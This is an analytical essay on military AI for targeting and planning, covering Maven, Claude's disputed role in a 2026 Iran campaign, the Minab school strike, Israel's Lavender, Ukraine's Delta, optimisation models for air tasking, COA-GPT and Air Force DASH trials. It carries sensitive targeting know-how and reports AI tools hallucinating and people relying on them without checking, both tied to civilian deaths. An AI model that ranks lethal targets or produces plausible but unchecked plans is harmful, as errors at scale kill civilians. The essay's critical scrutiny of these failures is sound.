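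The comparison was also between exercises and a war. The 2003 cell faced an enemy who was trying to deceive it, in cities full of civilians, while the exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Probasco does not say whether "performance" means targets per hour, time from detection to firing, or something else. Armies also gained better satellites, networks and drones in those two decades, so some of the reduction in staff would have come without Maven. The figure of 20 counts only the people in the cell, not the engineers at 21 or more companies or the intelligence analysts elsewhere whose databases the cell relied on.

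Probasco wrote the study in partnership with the corps, which shared data from the system and let the researchers watch its training. They could hardly have studied Maven without that help, but outsiders cannot check the result. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023–24.

The bigger problem is that the ratio measures labour but not accuracy. If the large cell handled 100 targets and got 3 wrong, and the small cell handled 100 and got 15 wrong, twenty people would still have done the work of 2,000. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no error rates to support this.

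Saving labour is still useful because smaller headquarters are easier to move and hide, and the people freed could spend their time checking targets. Army leaders seem to have wanted to use the saving to make more decisions instead. According to Probasco, they hoped that Maven would let firing units make a thousand good decisions in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

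### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says that Maven helped and that this was ten times what had been possible before Maven. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, an average of about 460 a day.

Nobody disputes that the military used Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises the account Stanley gave at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to Stanley, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action with munitions and directions of attack. Admiral Cooper had promised on 11 March that humans would make the final decisions, but his promise does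 not cover how much a person has to check before making one.

Claude's role is much less certain. Defense One (2026) describes it as one component of Maven. Military Times reported that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, suspiciously close to the number that American forces struck. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. No official account has settled whether Claude summarised reports about sites or drew up a strike list, which are very different roles.

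### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to about 180, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

The Pentagon has not published any findings on the strike. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike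 past November midterms* (The Straits Times) cited sources who said that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was still going on.

Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke anonymously, mostly to Bloomberg. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* sets out the sequence. Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. Images from 2018 show a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Others reviewed the building in later years but did not update that database. The school had its own website. The neglect may be partly because Iran's navy had not been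 a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which, according to The New York Times, focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former military officials blamed people for the strike, because people had maintained the data, which were out of date. It added that the military's AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a naval base is a known, fixed target. In September, Bloomberg's sources said Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's report, says some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

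These two accounts are largely compatible. The bad record was a human failure and predated the war by years, but somebody still had to catch it, and if the officials are right, some staff believed the software would. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and nothing public suggests that Maven malfunctioned. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. So the check those staff expected would have been useful, but it seems the system did not yet perform it.

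According to the officials, other causes were the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise the targets, and its cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. A faster targeting system made such an assault feasible, but people decided how many targets to hit and how many staff would check them.

The strike may well have happened without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, partly because American databases still had the embassy at its old address. Maven increases the number of old records that a headquarters can act on in a day. If one target record in 500 has an error this serious, a force that hits 100 targets a day makes such a mistake about every five days, and a force that hits 1,000 makes about two a day, even if its checks are as good as before.

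More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI decided on the strike by itself. Claims that it did are inference, and so is the broader argument from the campaign's critics that over-reliance on AI explains the damage to other civilian sites. Even if an officer approved the Minab target as Cooper promised, the missiles would still have hit the school.

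### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel's army has used two systems to recommend targets in Gaza: Gospel for buildings and other structures, and Lavender for people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group both with Maven and Ukraine's Delta, but add that the systems differ substantially.

Most of what the public has heard about Lavender comes from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, told him the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. They said the army let officers act on the software's results even after checking a sample and finding about 10 percent of them wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds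 on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also alleged that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant.

The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must examine every target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of the law and the army's own rules. In both accounts, a person approves the target before the strike, but the accounts differ on whether that person did any real checking. Records showing when each approval was made would do much to settle this, but the army has not published them.

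If the allegations are true, these errors are of a different kind from the one at Minab. A recent photograph would have shown the school's playground, but an analyst cannot tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to Hamas. The analyst has to infer that from the man's contacts, movements and phone, and cannot redo the inference in twenty seconds.

Delta is more like a shared map than a target recommender. Ukrainian units use it to post and view enemy positions reported by drones, satellites, other sensors and human informants, and soldiers can open it on an ordinary laptop or tablet. In a 2024 paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar asked whether Ukraine already had a working version of the network the Pentagon has been trying to build for years, which would link any sensor to any weapon. People who see a target on Delta still largely decide for themselves whether and how to attack it.

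Sharing also creates a weakness, because one unit's mistaken report appears on everyone's map. An intruder could do more harm by reading the positions or adding false ones. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta's users fake notices about security certificates that installed file-stealing software.

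## Scheduling aircraft, weapons and supplies

Finding targets faster helps only if aircraft, crews and weapons are free to attack them. Matching these to targets is probably the headquarters work that suits software best, because planners can write down the goal and the limits in advance. One limit might be that no pilot flies two missions at the same time, and a program can check several hundred flights against that rule in moments. Nobody can write such a complete rule for telling a howitzer from a lorry under a camouflage net.

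### A simple assignment model

Suppose an air base has one type of single-seat aircraft and one type of missile, and each aircraft flies at most once a day. The planner wants to attack the most valuable set of targets that the base can manage tomorrow. In symbols, the program should

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_i v_i\,y_i$$

within five limits:

1. $\sum_p c\,x_{pi} \ge n_i\,y_i$ for every target $i$. A target counts only if the aircraft sent against it carry enough missiles.
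2. $\sum_p \sum_i c\,x_{pi} \le M$. The plan cannot use more missiles than the base has.
3. $\sum_p \sum_i x_{pi} \le A$. It cannot use more aircraft than are ready to fly.
4. $\sum_i h_i\,x_{pi} \le H_p$ for every pilot $p$. No pilot flies longer than the rules allow.
5. $x_{pi} \le q_p$ for every pilot and target. Only a qualified pilot carries the missile.

The program chooses $x$ and $y$. It sets $x_{pi}$ to 1 if pilot $p$ flies against target $i$, and to 0 if not. It sets $y_i$ to 1 if target $i$ gets all the missiles it needs, and to 0 if not. Everything else comes from people or databases:

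- $v_i$ is the value of attacking target $i$.
- $n_i$ is the number of missiles target $i$ needs, and $c$ is the number one aircraft carries.
- $M$ is the stock of missiles, and $A$ is the number of aircraft ready to fly.
- $h_i$ is the length in hours of a mission against target $i$, and $H_p$ is the number of hours pilot $p$ may fly that day.
- $q_p$ is 1 if pilot $p$ is currently qualified to use the missile, and 0 if not.

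Real models are bigger. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes versions with limits on range, timing and which interceptor can engage which target, and notes that the computation needed grows rapidly with the size of the problem. Twenty pilots can be assigned to twenty flights, one each, in more than two billion billion ways. Good methods rule out most of them without trying each one, but planners also want a schedule that still works if an aircraft is late or a pilot is sick, which makes the search harder.

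In *NICE*, Kenworthy, Nayak and colleagues (2021) worked on scheduling with an American flying squadron. They trained a program by trial and error to build schedules that a delay would upset less, then used its outputs as weights in an ordinary assignment model. In computer experiments, these schedules had 33 to 48 percent fewer disruptions than a baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every workable schedule the same score. The gain in speed is more impressive. In some tightly constrained cases, a conventional model designed for robustness found no schedule in 90 minutes, while theirs took less than two seconds on average.

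### Four missiles and two pilots

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example that fits the simple model. A target needs four AGM-158Bs, long-range cruise missiles that require a specific pilot qualification. A squadron has two F-35s available, each able to carry two missiles, and two pilots to fly them, so $n = 4$, $c = 2$ and $A = 2$. If the base has four missiles, the mission takes five hours and each pilot may fly for eight hours, the program sends both pilots, the target gets its four missiles, and the plan receives the full value $v$.

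Now suppose one pilot's qualification lapsed last month. Under limit 5, that pilot cannot fly. The other pilot can carry only two missiles per trip, and a second trip would bring the day's flying to ten hours, which breaks limit 4. The squadron can no longer attack the target, so one entry in its files has reduced the plan's value from $v$ to zero.

A missing entry is worse, because whoever builds the software has to decide what a blank means. If a blank counts as "qualified", the program produces a plan that looks complete but that nobody can fly, and the squadron may discover this only when the order arrives. If a blank counts as "unqualified", the program may pass over a pilot who could have gone, and nobody will notice the error. A better algorithm would make the same mistake, so somebody has to ask the squadron whether the pilot is qualified.

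### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The American armed forces solve this kind of problem for hundreds of targets at a time in the joint air tasking cycle. Its main product, the air tasking order, lists every mission for one 24-hour period. Work on each order starts 72 hours before that period begins, so even when everything goes well, three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike.

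The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one of the two CSET researchers saw General Tommy Franks become frustrated with it when a couple of dozen targets already on file became urgent but could not be struck ahead of schedule. Aircraft on alert can handle a few surprises outside the cycle, but not dozens. Beckett, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, found that the cycle also lagged behind the fighting in Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State.

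Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose decision-support software for the middle of the cycle. They acknowledge that these systems do not exist, so the last column below describes what software might do, not measured results.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Product | Possible role for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive with the day's aims | Outside the proposal |
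| 2. Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | A prioritised target list | Keeps one current list for everybody |
| 3A. Weaponeering | 48 to 18, together with 3B | A weapon and aircraft for each target | Gathers facts; people choose |
| 3B. Allocation | 48 to 18, together with 3A | A master attack plan | Does most of the work; people review |
| 4. Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order and two supporting documents | Does most of the work; people review |
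| 5. Execution | From 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves | Outside the proposal; other tools exist |
| 6. Assessment | During and after the flights | Damage and mission reports | Outside the proposal; other tools exist |

Staffs repeat the stages and sometimes work on several at once, according to *The Tasking Cycle*, a U.S. Air Force doctrine document.

In stage 2, the software would mostly keep records. Staffs have recently built the target list mainly in Excel and PowerPoint, and officers at nearly every command the researchers contacted joked that Microsoft Office was their primary weapon. Secrecy rules and poor network connections often force commands to edit separate copies. If one command moves a clinic to the no-strike list while another plans from yesterday's copy, aircraft may still attack the clinic. A single shared list would prevent this. It would have helped at Minab only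 if it had also included data from the separate system where an analyst recorded the changes at the site. People would still have to judge whether each target is worth attacking.

Stage 3A, weaponeering, means choosing the type and number of weapons that will have the desired effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do this reliably and would leave it to experienced people. They argue this only briefly, but one of their examples shows the difficulty. The right bomb for a building depends on whether the commander wants to close it for a while, make it permanently unusable or destroy what is inside. Software could at least save telephone calls. Squadrons normally promise a fixed number of flights with a general-purpose load, so when a target needs something else, someone has to call them to ask what they have.

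Allocation, stage 3B, uses the assignment model on a much larger scale and adds tankers, escorts and jamming aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare it to the way FedEx, UPS and Amazon match parcels to vans. They expect a program to produce a plan in minutes and the whole stage to take a few hours with human review. A 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers implies that the stage takes 12 to 18 hours by hand.

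The bigger benefit may be in handling late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, partly because one new target can take aircraft from another mission, which changes the refuelling plan for a third, and so on. A program can work through those effects quickly. But it might also rewrite the orders of forty crews for a tiny improvement in the schedule's total score, so planners would need to penalise disruption in the scoring. The parcel comparison also leaves out the enemy, who may shoot down a tanker on which ten other missions depend.

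The Air Force has some figures for one part of this work, the planning of aerial refuelling. Poland's *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency* reports that Jigsaw, a digital tool launched in 2017, cut planning time at one operations centre from between 8 and 12 hours to 4. It also saved 1.8 tanker flights a day, or 3.6 percent, which implies a total of about 50. The figures come from the Air Force office that helped to fund Jigsaw's development. People achieved these gains by planning with a better tool, before Jigsaw had an automatic planning feature. The office forecast that this feature would cut the time to under half an hour and save another 10 percent.

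Stage 4 is tedious and easy to get wrong. Somebody has to give every aircraft a call sign, radio frequencies and a time to meet its tanker. The order has a rigid, machine-readable format, and an older Air Force system already generates it from the attack plan. The accompanying special instructions are partly prose, so a language model might help to draft them or to prepare versions for allies with the secrets removed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco prefer narrow jobs like these because such jobs leave less room for invented facts. But a careless edit could still remove a warning that an allied pilot needs.

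They do not say how short the whole cycle could become. They argue that faster steps rarely help much unless the armed forces also change who decides and who checks. For example, an attack plan computed in ten minutes still has to wait six hours if the general who must approve it is asleep for that long.

### Ammunition for the guns

The second case study deals with a side effect of Maven. Artillery that receives targets faster also runs out of shells faster. The Army resupplies its guns in four steps, which might work like this for the howitzers supporting the brigade at the river.

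1. The staff forecasts how many shells the guns will need, based on the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the targets, so software could make a first estimate.
2. The batteries report what they have and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software could combine them, and the Army is working on a digital version.
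3. The staff checks the figures and writes an order for ammunition, at present by hand. Software could keep a draft up to date until the commander is ready to send it.
4. The staff plans the delivery. This resembles parcel routing, except that UPS does not drive off-road or under fire. The program would need a live map of roads, obstacles and threats, and Army engineers are still developing the tools for one.

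Most problems are likely to start in step 2. If a battery reports 300 shells at dawn and fires 180 by noon, a plan based on the dawn figure may send the lorries elsewhere. Digital reports would reduce the delay but might not make the figures accurate. A battery commander who fears running out has a reason to report fewer shells than the battery holds, and a program would then send lorries to a battery that doesn't need them.

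This is a proposal, like the one for the air tasking cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for staff savings like those in the case where 20 people did the work of 2,000, but no trial has shown that either system would achieve them.

### Why data on friendly forces is scarce

The main obstacle in both cases, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, is getting data about one's own side. Delivery companies schedule well because they keep live records of their vehicles, warehouses and staff. The American armed forces have similar information, but it is scattered across squadron spreadsheets, depot files and people's memories. Planners often have to ask people for facts they need urgently, such as whether there are spare fuel tanks for a flight of jets, or which Tomahawks a ship can still fire after half its launch cells fail.

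This is partly because armed forces have treated such facts as administration. After twenty years of official instructions to share data, headquarters can follow intelligence and the positions of friendly units almost live. They have made much less progress with shell stocks, lorry drivers, spare parts and pilots' qualifications. The units that keep these records worry that outsiders will misread the records or find mistakes in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider those worries reasonable, but want the record-keepers to help design the shared system instead of withholding the data.

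CSET's first recommendation is to make the data available to software. The January 2026 memorandum orders the services to publish catalogues of the data they hold, which should help planners learn that a squadron has a file on qualifications, but someone in the squadron still has to update the file whenever a qualification lapses. Host (2026), in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*, reported that Colonel Ohlund, who leads work on the Air Force's battle-management system, was still looking in July 2026 for companies to help label its data by category.

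Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are probably right that the data will be harder to get than the software. The squadron that worked with Kenworthy and colleagues supplied the flight data and explained its rules, and few headquarters get that from every unit they depend on. But the argument that the software is achievable relies largely on the comparison with delivery firms, which keep the details of their algorithms secret. Like Delta's shared map, a complete central record would also give an intruder more to read, such as which jets cannot fly and which guns are nearly out of shells.

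### Who sets the values

Even with perfect data, the program needs the values $v_i$, and no database contains the correct ones. The proposed air tasking software would start from a prioritised target list that people had made based on the aims the commander set in stage 1.

The choice of numbers matters more clearly when weapons can miss. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives a standard version of the problem, in which the planner tries to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive:

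$$\sum_i a_i \prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $j$ hits it, and $x_{ij}$ is now the number of those weapons fired at it. The product is the probability that every weapon fired at the target misses, if the shots are independent.

Suppose a commander has two missiles, each with a 50 percent chance of hitting. A radar is worth 10 and a fuel depot is worth 4. Firing both missiles at the radar destroys an expected value of 7.5, while firing one at each target destroys 7, so the program assigns both to the radar. If the depot is worth 6, splitting the missiles destroys 8, so the program assigns one to each target. The radar ranks first in both cases, so ranking the targets is not enough to decide where the second missile should go, and someone also has to specify how much more the radar is worth.

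Some versions also subtract the cost of the weapons. A missile's price is easy to look up, but the value of saving one for next week depends on what the commander expects to happen then.

A busy staff may be tempted to let software supply these numbers too. According to one disputed account, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance in the Iran campaign. If a ranking like that fed directly into the scheduler, the officer who signed the air tasking order would be approving priorities that no person had set.

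## Drafting courses of action

A large language model can draft a plan without the values and limits that a scheduling program needs before it can start. Given text such as a mission statement, a list of units and some notes on the terrain, it writes something that resembles the plans in its training data. This is useful early in planning, when a staff has one paragraph of intent and no agreed numbers. But the model does not check the plan against quantities such as the width of a river or the number of boats available, unless its developers have connected it to a program that does.

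The most detailed public description of such a tool is *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a US Army Research Laboratory paper that includes the prompts and test results for an experimental planner.

### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

1. The researchers write standing instructions. The model is to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit one command. It may use two kinds of command: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
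2. They add doctrine to the same prompt, in three short notes that name the forms of manoeuvre (envelopment, frontal attack and so on) and the main offensive and defensive tasks. The model is not retrained on doctrine and reads these notes afresh each time.
3. The commander supplies the mission and the terrain in plain English. In the published test, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. A separate list gives the type and position of every unit, including every enemy unit. Some versions also take a picture of the map.
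4. Within seconds the model returns one or more courses of action in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Each has a name, a short explanation of the strategy and a command for each unit.
5. The software draws the plan as arrows on a map.
6. The commander types comments and the model redrafts, until the commander approves a version.
7. A simulator runs the approved plan several times and reports a score and the losses on each side.

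The fixed format in step 4 lets a short program check that every unit has an order and that every order is on the permitted list. Checking a plan written in ordinary prose is much harder. Such a program would have caught an error in the researchers' own prompt, where the sample plan contains a movement command that is not one of the two they allow.

Step 3 is generous to the model. The brigade at the river would pay a great deal for a complete list of enemy positions.

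### The StarCraft II test

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT on a custom map in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. In the scenario, Operation TigerClaw, 16 friendly units attack 17 enemy units across a river with four bridges. The enemy units hold fixed positions at the crossings and fire at whatever comes into range, while their aircraft fly a fixed patrol. COA-GPT used GPT-4 Turbo, except in the versions that read the map image, which used a related model. Both models are now several generations old.

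For each version of the tool, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50. Using only text and no human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI programs in the same scenario. The best of those programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT needed no training on the scenario.

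Human comments raised the scores further, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average. The expert played 15 games in real time with a mouse and keyboard, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and could not change it. The small gap is impressive given this restriction, but the enemy never changed its plan either, which made the restriction matter less.

The comments also contained much of the plan. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the same two comments on every plan. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout to hold one bridge and split everything else into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. Together they gave every friendly unit a task. The higher scores are therefore mainly evidence that the model can turn a sentence into 16 correct orders, which would save a staff officer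 some typing, and weaker evidence that it can devise a good attack.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs, even after both comments. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it could not adjust its orders during the battle. Other gains offset some of these losses in the score. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed. A tank platoon that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then wiped out still earned a net 10 points.

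The Army has kept developing COA-GPT, and in July 2026 it took the tool to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a two-week experiment at Fort Irwin, California. Soldiers could now draw on a shared map to show the software what they wanted, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). This should help, because a route around a wood is easier to draw than to describe in text. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it published the article five days before the experiment ended and gave no measured results. The laboratory also plans to study how planning staffs' work will change and which skills planners will need most.

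### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three rounds of an experiment in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each round, software teams had about two weeks to build and test tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force has not named the companies or said how much their tools relied on language models.

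Four companies and one Air Force team took part in DASH 1 in April 2025, with American and Canadian battle managers. The task was to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Crews first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. According to the official results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews with the software took a seventh of the time to decide. The software answered more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as the humans. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the crews always used the software second.

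In the DASH 2 test in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that human crews produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But some of the software's options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports one of his examples, a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. The aircraft, weapon and target in such a plan may all look right, so the person checking it has to consider the weather to catch the error.

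DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, reports in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. That looks more like a program listing combinations than a language model writing plans. About 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and Colonel Ohlund projected that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He thought the Air Force should organise its data better.

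The tools helped some people see more options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job better without putting a crew in danger.

Seven teams again took part in **DASH 3** in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the software had to generate whole courses of action, for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software took less than a minute and the humans about 19 minutes. The organisers judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans.

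The test conditions may help explain the 48 percent. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately pushed people outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, and they worked under time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for the systems they knew. The software teams received the same documents, but software retains details such as a missile's range throughout the hour.

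The company whose tool scored 97 percent had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that the tool could read them. The "less than a minute" presumably excludes that preparation. A headquarters in a war would have to repeat it whenever the data changed, or accept a lower score.

DASH 3 also doesn't show that the cloud problem is solved. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. None of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

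### Why the DASH figures differ

The published speeds range from seven times to 400 times faster than humans.

| Round | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | 7 times | Average decision time of crews with and without the software |
| DASH 2 | 16 times | Ohlund's figure for recommendations; method not published |
| DASH 2 | 120 times | 16 minutes against 8 seconds, for a whole set of options |
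| DASH 2 | 400 times | The same times, divided by three human options and ten machine options |
| DASH 3 | 10 times | Ohlund's "up to 90% faster" |
| DASH 3 | At least 19 times | 19 minutes against less than one minute |

The 400 is a calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and the 120 comes from the same two times. The figures most likely differ because some cover only the software's time, while others include the time of the people using it. The software may produce ten options in eight seconds, but a battle manager still has to read them. If a human crew needs 16 minutes, "16 times faster" would mean one minute, which is a believable time for a person to look at a ranked list and choose. The DASH 1 figure, which explicitly includes the crew, is the lowest of the six and probably the most useful to a commander who wants to know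 how much sooner an order will go out.

The reported number of options varies as well. Ten is about three times as many as three, but the U.S. Air Force's official account of DASH 2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gives the ratio as 30, which would be 90 options per problem against a baseline of three. The two most productive vendors generated about 300 per problem. These figures could all be correct if the Air Force averaged over seven very different tools, but it has not published the calculation.

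The official statement that the software's errors in DASH 2 were "on par" with humans' is compatible with General Claude's complaint, because the humans made mistakes too. But the same error rate is a greater burden when there are more options. If 30 percent of 6,000 options are invalid, a crew has to avoid 1,800 bad ones in an hour. Ranking the options helps only if the bad ones are ranked low, and a tool that overlooks clouds has no basis for ranking the infrared weapon low.

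An assessment team compared the two phases in DASH 1, and the Air Force evaluated the plans in DASH 3, but the public accounts leave out who judged whether the plans were valid, what criteria they used, and whether they knew which plans came from software. The 97 percent is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published scores for the other tools in DASH 3. I think the comparison with 48 percent shows only that a well-prepared tool beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems.

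The Air Force then connected several tools in a May 2026 experiment called MASH. One tool identified what was on the battlefield, another matched it with a weapon or other capability, and a third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said the data analysis was still going on. Errors compound when tools are connected. If three tools are each right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, the chain is right 91 percent of the time. A chain of 13 such steps would be right 67 percent of the time.

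### Thunderforge

DASH concerned decisions that battle managers make in minutes. Thunderforge, the Pentagon project behind Scale AI's claim of 36 percent faster planning, is for campaign planning at the operational level. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. The unit did not disclose the contract's value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). Anduril supplies its Lattice software for the project, and Microsoft supplies language models.

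DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* describes the software the Pentagon requested. It would summarise large volumes of information, find patterns in it, draft operation plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages and risks. In the design, some AI agents simulate the opposing sides, and the results feed back into the draft plan. A staff could then revise a plan many times before an officer had finished reading the first version. But the final plan could work much better against the simulated enemy than the real one, much as COA-GPT benefited from facing fixed defenders in StarCraft II.

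The American command for the Pacific planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that this was the first time the command had used online AI tools in this way (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). One exercise had already taken place, and the next phase would combine reasoning models with Thunderforge's agents and simulations. There is no known public account of how the tools performed, so Scale AI's percentage is still the only figure.

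In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design for automating the whole planning process. They note that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce because of secrecy.

### How generated plans go wrong

**Invented facts.** A language model may assign the river crossing to an engineer company that the brigade does not have. Ohlund's team saw no such inventions in DASH 3, probably in part because the tools worked from a fixed set of documents that people had checked. A program can also compare every unit and bridge in a draft with an approved list. Neither safeguard helps if the documents or the list are wrong. Ohlund still worries about models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms.

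A check for invented facts would not have caught the infrared weapon in the clouds, because the weapon was real and the software's mistake was to ignore a constraint. Developers can add a rule about clouds once someone notices the problem, but they can't write rules for problems nobody has thought of. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, therefore wants to keep the early uses narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that people can check software when they already have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. That is sensible, but it excludes many of the unfamiliar problems on which the software beat people most clearly in DASH 3.

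Park and colleagues point out that planners build their options around what they expect the enemy to do. If the analysis wrongly predicts that the enemy will defend a bridge, every generated plan may rely on that prediction and fail when the enemy withdraws and blows up the bridge. Asking for more options doesn't help if they all share that assumption.

A model asked for three plans may produce three versions of the same one. All three might rush the same bridge, one at midnight, one at two in the morning, and one at midnight with more smoke, under the names Hammer, Lightning and Shield. Goecks and Waytowich tried to prevent this by instructing COA-GPT to make its options significantly different and explain how they differ. But the model can write such an explanation even when the plans are nearly the same, so a commander should compare what the units do in each plan and ignore the names.

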